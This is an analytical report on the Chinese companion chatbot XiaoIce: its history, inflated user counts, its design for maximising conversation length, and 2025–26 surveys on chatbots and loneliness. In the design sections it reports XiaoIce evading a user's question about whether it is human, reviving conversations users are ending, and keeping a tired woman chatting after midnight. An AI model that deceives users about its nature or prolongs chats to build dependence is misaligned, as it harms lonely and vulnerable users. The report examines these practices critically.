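# XiaoIce and companion chatbots in China and Japan: evidence on users and social isolation

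## What is XiaoIce, and what is the dispute over companion chatbots and loneliness?

XiaoIce (小冰, "Little Ice") is a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in May 2014 and turned into a separate company in 2020. It is the best-known early companion chatbot, a program that people talk to mainly for company, affection or emotional support rather than for tasks. Its makers intended this from the start. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), Shum, He and Li, all then at Microsoft, wrote that such a program need not answer every question a user might have, because its main purpose is to be a "virtual companion".

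People disagree about whether companion chatbots are good for lonely people. Critics fear that a chatbot that is always available and never responds angrily will draw users away from other people. The company has responded that many of its users had nobody to talk to in the first place.

### From WeChat to a separate company

Microsoft released XiaoIce on 29 May 2014 on WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), the developers' own technical account, reports that users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours. Tencent then banned it. *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (Global Voices, 2014), written a few weeks later, dates the ban to six days after the launch. *Love Bytes* (The World of Chinese, 2021) says it came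 after three days and gives data privacy as the reason. About a month after the ban, Microsoft revived the chatbot on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, where it soon had more than 400,000 followers.

From there it spread to more than 40 platforms. In China these included QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, and once again WeChat. A Japanese version, Rinna, followed in 2015 on LINE, Japan's main messaging app. Versions for the United States, India and Indonesia came later under other names.

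XiaoIce disappeared from two Chinese platforms, QQ in 2017 and WeChat in 2019, though it later returned to QQ. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* (December 2020) links these disappearances to sexual and political conversations that Chinese media regulators would not accept. In one of them, XiaoIce told a user that its Chinese dream was to move to the United States. The developers responded by adding a large filter, which Li Di, the head of the team, admitted made the chatbot "dumber". Some long-standing users were upset, and one asked the reporter to tell Li, "Please don't take her away."

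Microsoft announced the spin-off on 13 July 2020. Its statement, which the technology site Synced carried as *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020), named Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, as chairman and Li Di as chief executive. Microsoft kept an investment and licensed the technology to the new firm. Caixin Global's *Microsoft Spins Off 'Sassy' Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that Microsoft's share would be small and that the staff would shrink by two thirds, neither of which the announcement had mentioned. The spin-off included Rinna, and Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Spin Out Xiaoice to Advance Chinese Chatbot Business* reported that Chen Zhan would continue to run it from Japan.

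### How many people used it

Almost every description of XiaoIce repeats its developers' figure of 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues give this figure for July 2018 and call these people "active users", but they add in brackets that they mean subscribed users. Internet companies normally count users as active if they have opened a service within the past day or month. A subscribed user has added the account at some point and may never have written to it again. The figure is therefore closer to the number of sign-ups than to the number of people talking to XiaoIce.

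Zhou and colleagues also give the number for each generation of the software:

| Launch of generation | Countries | "Active" (subscribed) users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | China | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | China | 5 million |
| August 2015 | China, Japan | 20 million |
| August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 150 million |
| August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 500 million |
| July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 660 million |

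The steepest rise, from 150 to 500 million users, came with the generation that added India and Indonesia. Some growth may also have come from other organisations' characters, to which Microsoft lent the technology from 2015. These included more than 60,000 official accounts, some of them customer-service bots for firms such as the convenience-store chain Lawson. If the total includes people who wrote to those accounts, many of them wanted customer service rather than companionship.

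Shum and colleagues, writing in the same year, credit XiaoIce with 100 million users. Shum and Li Di co-wrote both papers, so the lower figure is not an outside challenge to the company's number. The smaller figure may count each person once, while the larger may count the same person again on each platform. Or the smaller figure may be older, since it falls between the totals for August 2015 and August 2016. Neither figure shows how many people talked to XiaoIce in a given month, or how many kept using it after the novelty wore off.

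There are other reasons to treat the 660 million figure with caution. Spencer (2018), in *Much more than a chatbot*, an article for Microsoft's news site, calls the same people "online users", which sounds more active than "subscribed". Nearly three years later, Chen (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, still gave 660 million as the current worldwide total, although XiaoIce had lost its place on WeChat, changed owners and brought out new products. A measure of regular use would have changed in that time. Chen also put the number of users in China at 150 million. That would leave about half a billion in the other four countries, which is hard to reconcile with Sixth Tone's description of XiaoIce's fans as mostly Chinese, so the two totals most likely count different things.

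Li told Chen that XiaoIce accounted for 60 percent of all interactions between humans and AI worldwide. This is also a company statement, and the number of interactions is a poor guide to companionship because XiaoIce was also a voice assistant on most Chinese-branded phones, where even a request for the weather would count. Perhaps the best hint of sustained use comes from Zhou and colleagues. They calculated their main measure of success, conversation-turns per session (the average number of exchanges in one conversation), from the conversations of "millions of active users" over periods of one to six months. Those users may have been only a sample. It still seems safe to say that XiaoIce had millions of repeat users, but this evidence doesn't establish that it had hundreds of millions.

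### Who used it, and why

Public information about these users comes from Li Di and from journalists' interviews. Li told Sixth Tone in 2020 that 75% of the Chinese users were male, that they were young on average, and that around 15% were elderly. He said most came from "sinking markets", a business term for small towns and villages that are less developed than the big cities. The company published no data that outsiders could use to check this breakdown. In 2021 Li told Chen that use peaked between 11pm and 1am, which he took as a sign of how badly people needed company. He argued that even at its worst, XiaoIce was better than lying awake "staring at the ceiling". The late hours are consistent with Li's interpretation, but people with plenty of friends also look at their phones in bed.

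The users Sixth Tone found described themselves as lonely and introverted, with low self-esteem. One said of XiaoIce, "Nobody talks with me except her." Another was a young man in rural Hebei with a disability in one leg, whose girlfriend had left him after she met him in person and saw it. He told the reporter that he had been on a rooftop, thinking of killing himself, and came down because of a reply from XiaoIce. He came to regard the chatbot as his girlfriend but had not given up on meeting someone, and he kept a barbell and self-help books about charming women in his room. A third user, born with brittle bone disease, had started writing to XiaoIce at 16 and called it his first love.

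Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing whom Chen interviewed, worked long hours and had friends who were too busy to see much of her. After a bad break-up, she took up with a virtual boyfriend that she had set to be "mature". The company had introduced partners whose name, sex and personality users could choose in August 2020, and by the following year thousands of young women were trading tips about theirs in online forums. Laura, a 20-year-old student in Zhejiang, fell in love with the chatbot and needed months to accept that no real person was writing to her. She was still struggling to detach herself when Chen interviewed her. Her case comes close to emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot to manage one's feelings, with distress when it is unavailable or difficulty in cutting down.

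Journalists look for striking cases, so these stories don't show how common such attachments were. They are more useful for checking the company's account of how people use its virtual partners. Li said the partners were only a "rebound", something to lean on while searching for a human partner. The man in Hebei used XiaoIce in roughly that way, but several others did not, and one hoped it would some day be able to hold his hand. Chen Jing, a scholar of digital humanities at Nanjing University, told Sixth Tone that such systems can draw vulnerable people into a form of addiction and leave them open to exploitation. Li responded to this kind of criticism by saying that XiaoIce would not exist in a perfect social environment.

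### What became of XiaoIce

The new company did well for a while. Chen reported a valuation of more than $1 billion in 2021. That September, the company released a ninth generation of the software and its own social app, Xiaoice Island, and reopened XiaoIce on WeChat. In 2023 it began selling chatbot "clones" of celebrities and ordinary people. It put much of its effort into virtual presenters and digital employees for corporate customers.

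It then missed the shift to large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and run the later Chinese companion apps. Li gave his version of events in an interview with the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *独家对话"小冰之父"* ("Exclusive conversation with the 'father of XiaoIce'", 2026). According to Li, Shum was the real controlling shareholder and would not let the team train large models in China in 2023, so Li had the Japanese team train them instead. Li says the company removed him while he was investigating corruption inside it. The body of the article dates his departure to 2024, but its summary says 2023. All this is one side's account of a fight over control.

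At the end of 2025 Li founded a new company, Nextie (明日新程), with former colleagues. Its first product is a group of AI agents that discuss a user's problem among themselves and can disagree with the user. It entered closed testing on 17 September 2026. Li has changed his mind about selling companionship, at least as a product by itself. He told 凤凰网 that emotional companionship was never a separate line of business, and that building a virtual boyfriend just for chatting is thinking too small.

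XiaoIce has largely disappeared from public view. The company's core app, X Eva, has shut down, and most of the founding team has left. It is unclear whether the original character still replies on some partner's platform, but the service that reporters described in 2020 and 2021 no longer exists in that form. Researchers can no longer survey its users, so other chatbots are now the main subjects for research.

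### Loneliness, isolation and two hypotheses

Melissa and the man who said that nobody else talked to him had different problems, which researchers call loneliness and social isolation. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Social isolation is having few contacts with other people, whether or not one minds. Melissa was lonely but not isolated, since she had colleagues and a friend who introduced her to XiaoIce. Many people are both lonely and isolated, which is one reason writers on chatbots so often treat them as the same thing.

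The distinction matters for companion chatbots because a program can change one without the other. Someone who spends every evening with XiaoIce may feel much less lonely while seeing the same number of people as before, or fewer. A researcher who asks only about feelings will then record a success, even though counting visits and phone calls might show no benefit, or harm.

According to the displacement hypothesis, people give a chatbot time and feeling that they would otherwise give to other people. If this is right, people who take up a chatbot should afterwards see or call others less than before, and the heaviest users should show the largest drop. Some of the lost contact should return when they stop using it. Loneliness might fall at first, since the chatbot is pleasant company, and rise later as friendships lapse.

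The compensation hypothesis is that a chatbot provides company to people who lack it without reducing their human contact. If so, people with few contacts should take up chatbots more readily than others, feel less lonely as a result, and have as much contact with people as before. That contact may even grow if practice with a chatbot makes them less shy. Li's "rebound" is an optimistic version of this idea.

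Both hypotheses predict that chatbot users will be lonelier than other people at any given time, either because lonely people seek out chatbots (compensation) or because chatbots help make users lonely (displacement). A cross-sectional survey, which collects answers only once, cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers need to follow the same people over time, or assign chatbots at random and see what happens to participants' social lives.

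The same hypothesis does not have to be right for everybody. A housebound man with no visitors loses very little human contact by spending an hour with a chatbot, while a student who does the same might miss an evening with her flatmates. Averaging the effects on both people could give a result near zero that is accurate for neither.

### Evidence from outside East Asia

Studies in Western countries have found support for parts of both hypotheses, most clearly for short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which people felt less lonely after about 15 minutes with a companion chatbot. The chatbot helped about as much as talking with another person and more than watching online videos. Participants who used a chatbot daily for a week also reported relief. These experiments are good evidence that the comfort is real, but a week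 is too short for a friendship to lapse, so they don't test whether chatbots displace friendships.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, as compensation predicts. But people who used it for companionship also reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and had little support from other people. This finding does not fit the idea that chatbots fully make up for missing friends, but it also does not show that chatbots lowered users' well-being, because unhappier people may have turned to them more.

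A 2026 study in *Psychological Science* comes closer to the evidence needed to resolve the dispute. The researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, long enough to examine whether chatbot use came before or after changes in people's sense of connection. The two measures of connection they used gave different results. With only one, they could have reported a simpler finding, so anyone comparing studies of chatbots and loneliness needs to check first what each team measured.

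## How was XiaoIce designed to keep people talking?

XiaoIce's developers mainly measured the length of conversations, in conversation-turns per session (CPS), and tried to make CPS as high as possible over the long run. They did not measure loneliness or contact with other people. Zhou and colleagues explain how the developers tried to raise CPS in a 2020 paper in *Computational Linguistics*.

### The persona

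To choose a character for XiaoIce, the developers collected the conversations of millions of people. They labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired people were young and female. The developers therefore gave the Chinese WeChat version the persona of an 18-year-old girl (19 according to Shum and colleagues) who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. They used other personas on other platforms and in other countries.

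This method identifies people who are polite online, but it doesn't show whom lonely people would like to talk to or whose company would do them good. It also produced the persona of an affectionate teenage girl for an audience that was three-quarters male, by Li Di's later figures.

The persona affected everything XiaoIce wrote, because the team removed any stored replies that didn't suit the character. When a user asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, XiaoIce answered that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

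### How the system chose a reply

Zhou and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one. At every turn the program goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the state of the dialogue, which includes the messages so far and an estimate of the user's mood and interests.
2. It picks a skill. XiaoIce had 230 of these, including weather reports and counting sheep at bedtime. The most important was Core Chat, which handled open-ended conversation.
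3. Within that skill, it picks a reply.
4. The user's response acts as the reward and creates the next state.

A policy π chooses an action *a* = π(*s*) in each state *s*, and the designers want the policy with the highest expected conversation-turns per session (CPS). If every further exchange earns a reward of one, a session's total reward equals the number of exchanges.

The model guided the design, but engineers wrote the rules for most skills by hand and trained other parts separately, so no single algorithm learned by itself how to hold people's attention. The engineers then ran A/B tests, which compare users who have a new feature with users who don't, and looked mainly at CPS and the number of active users. In their conclusion, Zhou and colleagues list training the whole system together as future work.

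XiaoIce estimated the user's mood with what its developers call the empathetic computing module. The module first rewrote a message so that it made sense alone, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then labelled the message's topic, purpose, emotion and opinion, and added any information from the user's profile about age, sex, interests, job and personality. Finally, it produced a similar description of the reply XiaoIce should give. In one example, the user was a 25-year-old salesman whose mood had gone from sad to neutral, and the module specified a happy, positive reply on the same topic.

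When the team tested this module on Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Perhaps empathy attracted people without making them talk longer. But one module seems unlikely to explain tenfold growth, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many users the version without it gained in that time.

In Core Chat, candidate replies came from stored conversations, from a neural network that wrote new sentences, and from a collection of lines taken from lectures and news articles. By May 2018 the store held more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's own chats, and 70% of XiaoIce's responses came from there. A ranking program scored the candidates, and the team trained it on examples rated from 0 to 2. A reply got 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going,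 and 2 if it was empathetic, in character and likely to drive the conversation forward. When a user had a stomach ache, asking about drinking hot water got a 1, while inviting the user to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction got a 2.

Another component, the topic manager, proposed a new subject when a conversation seemed to be running out. The signs included XiaoIce repeating what the user had just written, or the user sending bland messages like "OK" and "I see". It favored subjects that were fresh, popular, related to the conversation and likely to interest that user. In a month-long test, this added 0.5 turns to the average Core Chat session. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the salesman, who had complained of boredom and said he was going to bed. XiaoIce told him to go ahead, but said it would be dreaming of its idol, a pop singer. He asked about the singer, XiaoIce brought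 up a song, and the chat went on for another nine turns.

All of this predates the large language models behind today's companion apps, which generate each reply from scratch. XiaoIce's results show what its designers were aiming for, but they aren't evidence of how long people talk to current chatbots, or why.

### What CPS measures

The calculation itself is simple:

CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions

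A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. If one user has two sessions of 40 turns each and another has ten sessions of 8 turns each, both have exchanged 80 turns. The first user's CPS is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, and the second's is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. Their combined CPS is 160 ÷ 12, or about 13, so the second user lowers the average despite having five times as many sessions.

XiaoIce's average rose quickly and then stopped rising:

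| Launch of generation | Average CPS | Some of the main additions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | Text chat with stored replies |
| July 2014 | 7 | Use on several platforms |
| August 2015 | 19 | Images and voice |
| August 2016 | 23 | Special chat modes for music and films |
| August 2017 | 23 | Neural network for replies, two-way voice calls |
| July 2018 | 23 | Empathy models, control of smart devices |

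Zhou and colleagues argue that the empathy models helped keep the figure at 23 while the team added skills that shorten conversations, such as switching off a lamp. This is plausible, but the figure had levelled off two years earlier.

They compare 23 with 1 to 3 for personal assistants such as Siri, and with 14.6 for the chatbots in a 2018 competition run by Amazon. Assistants are a weak comparison, since a good one finishes quickly. They also report a CPS of only 9 for conversations between humans, from their own user study, which they don't describe. CPS counts only messages, so the higher figure doesn't make XiaoIce better company than a friend. Two friends can settle in three messages where to have dinner and then spend the evening together.

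The longest session that Shum and colleagues report took place in China and lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. The records for XiaoIce's sister chatbots were 2,418 turns in 17 hours for Rinna in Japan and 2,791 turns in almost 24 hours for Zo in the United States. Zhou and colleagues checked with these users that a bot had not written their messages. Shum and colleagues present the long sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Neither team describes the person who talked for 29 hours, and a session that long is at least as much a reason to worry about the user.

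### One user over two months

To show how a bond forms, Zhou and colleagues follow one man through extracts from five sessions.

In session 1, one user tried out XiaoIce's functions and asked whether it was human. It replied, "you'll know it after chatting with me more." When he asked whether it was really an AI chatbot, it answered, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." By session 6, within two weeks, he was discussing a Japanese comic he liked. In session 20, at four weeks, he wanted to know what kind of boys girls prefer, and XiaoIce had given him a nickname.

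By session 42, after seven weeks, the user was talking to XiaoIce almost every day. He told it that he had never had such a feeling before, and they wished each other good night. Two weeks later, in session 71, he reported that a woman had just turned him down because she loved someone else. XiaoIce called him smart, cute and handsome. When he wondered if he had told her too late, it advised him to be earlier next time and assured him there would be a next time. Zhou and colleagues write that by then he preferred XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to.

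The case supports both sides of the dispute over companion chatbots. After nine weeks of frequent chatting, the man was still approaching women, and XiaoIce encouraged him to keep trying, which is consistent with the compensation hypothesis. However, XiaoIce also dodged a direct question about what it was and used the question to keep him chatting. Someone who turns to a chatbot first whenever he has trouble may also turn to friends less, but we can't tell whether this man did because the logs contain only what he wrote to XiaoIce. For the same reason, the developers' statement that he preferred XiaoIce to other listeners is their interpretation. They also chose this example, the only one they follow over time.

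### Does a high CPS mean good company?

A chatbot can inflate its CPS by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", because users then have to write more. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), a paper on chatbots for Amazon's Alexa, raises the same problem. The researchers sampled conversations and judged the effect negligible, but still recruited over 2,000 users to rate directly how engaging their conversations were.

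Zhou and colleagues defend conversation-turns per session (CPS) as a long-term measure. They averaged it over one to six months and considered it together with the number of active users. They argue that few people return to a chatbot that gives bland answers, so such answers would eventually lower both figures. By the same reasoning, a useful skill that shortens today's chat can raise both figures later, because the user comes to trust XiaoIce and returns.

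This is a reasonable defence against crude tricks, but CPS contributes less to it than they suggest. CPS is an average over sessions, so people who stop using a chatbot no longer count towards it. If the chatbot drives away casual users and keeps the most talkative ones, its CPS will go up. Detecting the loss therefore requires a count of people still using the chatbot, which the published subscriber totals don't provide. The team may have used a stricter count in its own tests.

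Evidence from Zo also suggests that long sessions are not the same as lasting use. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete logs of 2,000 anonymous users, whom judges sorted by their apparent reason for chatting. People looking for companionship averaged 18.5 exchanges per session. Trolls, who were trying to provoke Zo into saying something offensive, averaged 18.9, and people who were merely testing it averaged 21.1. Session length alone therefore could not distinguish people looking for companionship from trolls.

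The number of sessions separated these groups much better. Companionship seekers had 8.8 on average, compared with 4.7 for trolls and 3.4 for testers. Among all users, the tenth with the longest sessions came back less often than average. Brinkman and Grudin caution that this is only a correlation. Zo also retained almost nothing between conversations, which may have put off people who had confided in it at length. The user categories are rough too, since the first three judges agreed on only 20% of users. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a high CPS indicates a long relationship.

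More fundamentally, CPS does not show whether a 23-turn conversation filled an empty evening or replaced dinner with friends. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often users saw or called other people before or after they started using XiaoIce, so their data cannot show whether it made up for a lack of human contact or reduced that contact.

In the logs, Brinkman and Grudin's analysts noticed that many of the people who treated Zo as a friend seemed to be young, and complained of having no friends or of being bullied on social media. This suggests that some isolated people sought out such chatbots, but it doesn't show what happened to their social lives afterwards.

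### What the developers wrote about the risks

In a section on ethics, Zhou and colleagues ask whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from the world by talking only with XiaoIce. They say users should decide, unless XiaoIce detects that they may harm themselves or others. The system may then force someone who has talked for too long to take a break, or suggest that someone who starts a long conversation at 2am go to bed.

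The one concrete safeguard they describe is a 30-minute timeout on each session, meant to make people take small breaks during very long conversations. They don't explain how one session could still last 29 hours. In the study of Zo, a session ended when the user had been silent for 30 minutes. If XiaoIce's timeout worked the same way, it only recorded breaks that people were already taking. Another possibility is that the team introduced the timeout after the 29-hour session.

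One conversation the developers showcase seems to conflict with the advice about bedtime. At half past midnight, a woman waiting for a late train wrote that she was exhausted and wished XiaoIce good night. It answered that it wasn't sleepy yet. It suggested bed in its next message but kept answering and asking questions for 34 turns, over half an hour, as she talked about love and loneliness. The developers count this as a success because she ended up in a better mood, and they may be right.

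XiaoIce's designers also admit that its "perfect" personality is impossible to find in a real person, and that users might form unrealistic expectations and become addicted. Their remedy is to ensure that nobody is confused about whether they are talking to a machine, but XiaoIce's answers in session 1 did not meet that standard. They add that XiaoIce can never replace a human companion and should be a "proxy" that helps users connect with other people, for example through games and discussions in group chats. They give no figures on how many users made friends that way, or on how often the system told users to go to bed.

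## What do studies in China find about companion chatbots, loneliness and contact with other people?

The main Chinese surveys of companion chatbot users date from 2025 and 2026, after XiaoIce had largely disappeared. They cover later apps for chatting with invented characters, such as Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao, and general chatbots that some people also use for company, such as Doubao and DeepSeek. XiaoIce worked differently, so the results may not apply to it.

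Most of the evidence comes from three surveys published in autumn 2026. They seem to contradict each other, partly because they compare different groups of people.

### Young users who say AI has replaced meeting people

Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. Heavier users tended to be lonelier, with a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

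Xiao also asked whether chatting with AI had replaced seeing people in person. Heavier users believed this more often, and users who believed it were lonelier. Each extra point on the five-point scale of AI use was associated with 0.398 more points on the five-point scale for this belief. Among people with the same level of use, each extra point of belief was associated with 0.213 more points on the four-point loneliness scale. The belief therefore accounted statistically for about a third of the link between use and loneliness (0.398 × 0.213 = 0.085, out of a total of 0.254 points).

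The measure behind this evidence for displacement is weak. In response to one statement, users reported whether they arranged fewer meetings *because* they often chatted with AI. Someone who rarely chats with AI can hardly agree with that, however few people they see. The wording therefore creates part of the correlation between use and displacement, as Xiao acknowledges. To respond to the statements, users also have to work out why their social lives changed, which is difficult. A lonely person may blame the app for friendships that had already lapsed.

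Xiao also measured contact more directly, by how often people met friends or family each week. Heavier users met others slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.11, so use accounts for about 1% of the variation in meetings. People who met others less often were slightly lonelier (−0.09). Multiplying these two correlations gives about 0.01, compared with the overall correlation of 0.35 between use and loneliness. On this rough calculation, reduced contact explains almost none of the link.

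Chatbots could still be displacing contact with other people. A sociable student could give up two evenings a week with friends and still see people more often than a shy classmate, and a survey taken only once would miss the change. But the survey offers much stronger evidence that users *feel* AI has replaced people than that it actually has.

Perceived displacement seems to matter more to some users than to others. Xiao measured how strongly people define themselves through their close relationships. Among those who did so strongly, each point of perceived displacement was associated with 0.34 more points of loneliness, compared with 0.08 among those who did so least. Perhaps people who care less about close relationships don't mind seeing less of others, or lonely people who value relationships are quicker to notice that they have lost contact.

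### Older people in Guangzhou

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over through six community health centres in Guangzhou. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used AI for company, to share their experiences or feelings, or for reassurance. Most of these 168 used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

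The users had fewer human ties than the non-users. A third of them fell below the usual cut-off for a limited social network, compared with 17% of non-users. Yet the users were less lonely, averaging 5.0 on a scale from 3 to 9, compared with 5.9 for non-users. The compensation hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how the gap varied with human connectedness, which they scored from 0 to 30 by asking how many relatives and friends people saw, could confide in and could ask for help. They adjusted for age, health, income, education, recent bereavement and other circumstances. Their estimate comes to:

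Difference in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (connectedness − 15.7) ÷ 5

The first number is the gap between users and non-users at average connectedness, and the second shows how much the gap shrinks for every five extra points. For somebody with a score of 12, the calculation is −1.175 + 0.587 × (−0.74), or −1.61. The results for people with low, middle and high connectedness in this sample are:

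| Connectedness score | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (low) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (middle) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (high) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Loneliness falls steeply as human ties increase among non-users but hardly changes among users. The chatbot may supply much of the company that poorly connected people lack. However, well-connected people are less lonely to begin with, so a chatbot has less room to reduce their loneliness, and the lowest possible score on the loneliness scale is 3.

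The larger problem is that people chose whether to use AI. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users. They may also have been more outgoing or less lonely before they started, but Chen and colleagues had no earlier measurements to check this. About a quarter of the users had someone to help them operate the app, and for an isolated person that help is itself human contact. When the researchers excluded these users, the gap still depended on connectedness, slightly more strongly than before. They did not ask whether users' contact with family and friends had changed since they started using AI.

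The average also doesn't show how users differed from one another. Chen and colleagues measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, using four statements, including one about feeling unsettled when the usual AI application is unavailable. Each additional point was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher, after adjusting for human connectedness and how often people used AI. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness.

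On these figures, a user about one and a half points more dependent than average would be roughly as lonely as a similar non-user. This is only a rough estimate because it combines two separate models. A single survey also cannot show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

### Students followed for a semester

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed the same 1,200 students three times, about eight weeks apart. The students attended four colleges in Jiangxi and Guangdong and used general-purpose chatbots for an average of 38.5 minutes a day. Hu asked how supported they felt when using AI, with items such as "I feel cared for", rather than just how much they used it.

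Hu used repeated surveys to test whether students who felt more supported by AI were less lonely eight weeks later than their earlier loneliness would predict. The analysis also accounted for social anxiety, depression and how supported students felt by other people.

The answer was yes for only one of the two intervals. The table gives the change in the later outcome, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of extra AI support:

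| Later outcome | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Social anxiety | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Between the second and third surveys, the effect on loneliness is small, about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32. The estimate also depends on the adjustments, shrinking from −0.17 to −0.09 with the fewest controls.

The link with social anxiety was more consistent. Students who felt supported by AI were more anxious than their earlier answers predicted, and by the next survey, more anxious students had become lonelier than expected. Average anxiety in the whole group still fell during the semester. Students who felt supported by AI may have been getting less practice with people, but Hu did not measure how often they saw anyone. Equally, students who were struggling socially may have found AI more comforting.

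The link between AI support and loneliness depended heavily on human support. Among students who felt well supported by family and friends at the start, each additional standard deviation of perceived AI support went with 0.29 standard deviations less loneliness at the third survey. Among those with little human support, the figure was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, so they showed no measurable benefit or harm from feeling supported by AI. These students also had the greater need, since weak human support at the start strongly predicted later loneliness.

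Hu's results warrant caution. Hu changed the statistical model after the first version fitted poorly. A stricter version, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, did not produce a stable result. Hu also recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, so the results may look more certain than they are.

The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average scores at the second and third surveys were almost identical, at 12.4 and 12.5, with a similar spread, yet Hu reports that 55% of students reached the threshold for moderate depression at the second survey and 73% at the third. Either way, the group was unusually distressed, so other students might respond differently.

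### Where the three surveys agree and conflict

The findings of Xiao and of Chen and colleagues can both be true, because Xiao compared users only with one another, while the Guangzhou study mainly compared users with non-users. For example, if non-users average 6 on a loneliness scale, casual users 4 and heavy users 5, then users are less lonely than non-users, even though heavy users are lonelier than casual ones.

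The Guangzhou survey found a partly similar pattern, in that users were less lonely as a group but dependent users were lonelier. However, loneliness there was associated with dependence, not frequency of use. Xiao's measure of use may also partly reflect dependence. It was based on how far people agreed with statements about using AI for company, and it correlated more strongly with loneliness than daily time on the apps did (0.35 against 0.20). Age and choice of app might also explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

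The conflict between Chen and colleagues' findings and Hu's is harder to resolve. In Guangzhou, Chen and colleagues found that AI use was associated with the largest reduction in loneliness among people with the fewest human ties. In Hu's study, only students with strong human support seemed to benefit. It is therefore unclear whether companion chatbots help most where they are most needed or mainly add to the comfort of people who already have others to turn to.

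The two surveys' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted available relatives and friends, whereas Hu asked students how supported they felt. A widow with one devoted daughter could score low on Chen's measure and high on Hu's. Retired people with few contacts may also want conversation, which a chatbot can provide at any hour, while a student without friends may want to belong to a group.

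Hu's design is better at showing what came first, but the benefit appeared in only one interval. The Guangzhou result is larger and clearer, but it could reflect differences between people who chose to use AI and those who didn't. Neither survey is strong enough evidence to dismiss the other, and it is too early to recommend chatbots to isolated people based on the Guangzhou figures alone.

### Does loneliness make users dependent?

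In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) studied dependence on companion chatbots among 666 adults, mostly recruited from online communities of companion users. Their measure of dependence included failed attempts to cut down, anxiety when the companion was unavailable, and sometimes putting it ahead of real people. Users who found their companion more humanlike, and who felt freer, more accepted and more capable when talking to it, were more dependent.

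The title overstates the results. In the full sample, this kind of satisfaction went with more dependence among lonely users than among others. But among the 583 users of five named companion apps, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083), so the full-sample result depended a good deal on 83 people who used other products. Loneliness also had no direct relationship with dependence once Liu and colleagues accounted for the other factors. The survey therefore provides little evidence that lonely people are generally more prone to dependence.

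The survey also shows that enthusiastic users are not necessarily isolated. About 45% of respondents saw family or friends in person at least five days a week, while 12% saw them zero days a week. People who answer surveys in online communities may be more sociable than other users, so the true share of isolated users could be higher.

### Attachment and real-world social life

An earlier survey with the same lead author, *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026), points in the opposite direction to Xiao's. Among 612 people questioned in 2025, those who were more attached to their AI companion reported more participation in real-world social life (correlation 0.43). The researchers suggest that attachment makes people less lonely, happier and clearer about who they are, which gives them confidence with others.

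The measure of participation mostly covers attitudes, such as willingness to join group activities, finding company energizing, and confidence about keeping up offline relationships. Only one of its five statements, about often arranging gatherings, clearly describes behavior, so a cheerful person might agree with all five without having gone out that month.

The sample is a more serious problem. The researchers required six months of continuous use, but 39% of respondents had used their app for less than three months. A quarter held doctorates, and almost a quarter were over 65. Answers about income, marital status and choice of app were split almost evenly among the options, as they would be if people had ticked boxes at random. This survey deserves much less weight than the others.

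The ten interviews that preceded it are more informative about how effects could differ between users or situations. One user had learned from the companion how to joke with colleagues and now spoke up more offline. Another retreated to the app during arguments "because it never argues back."

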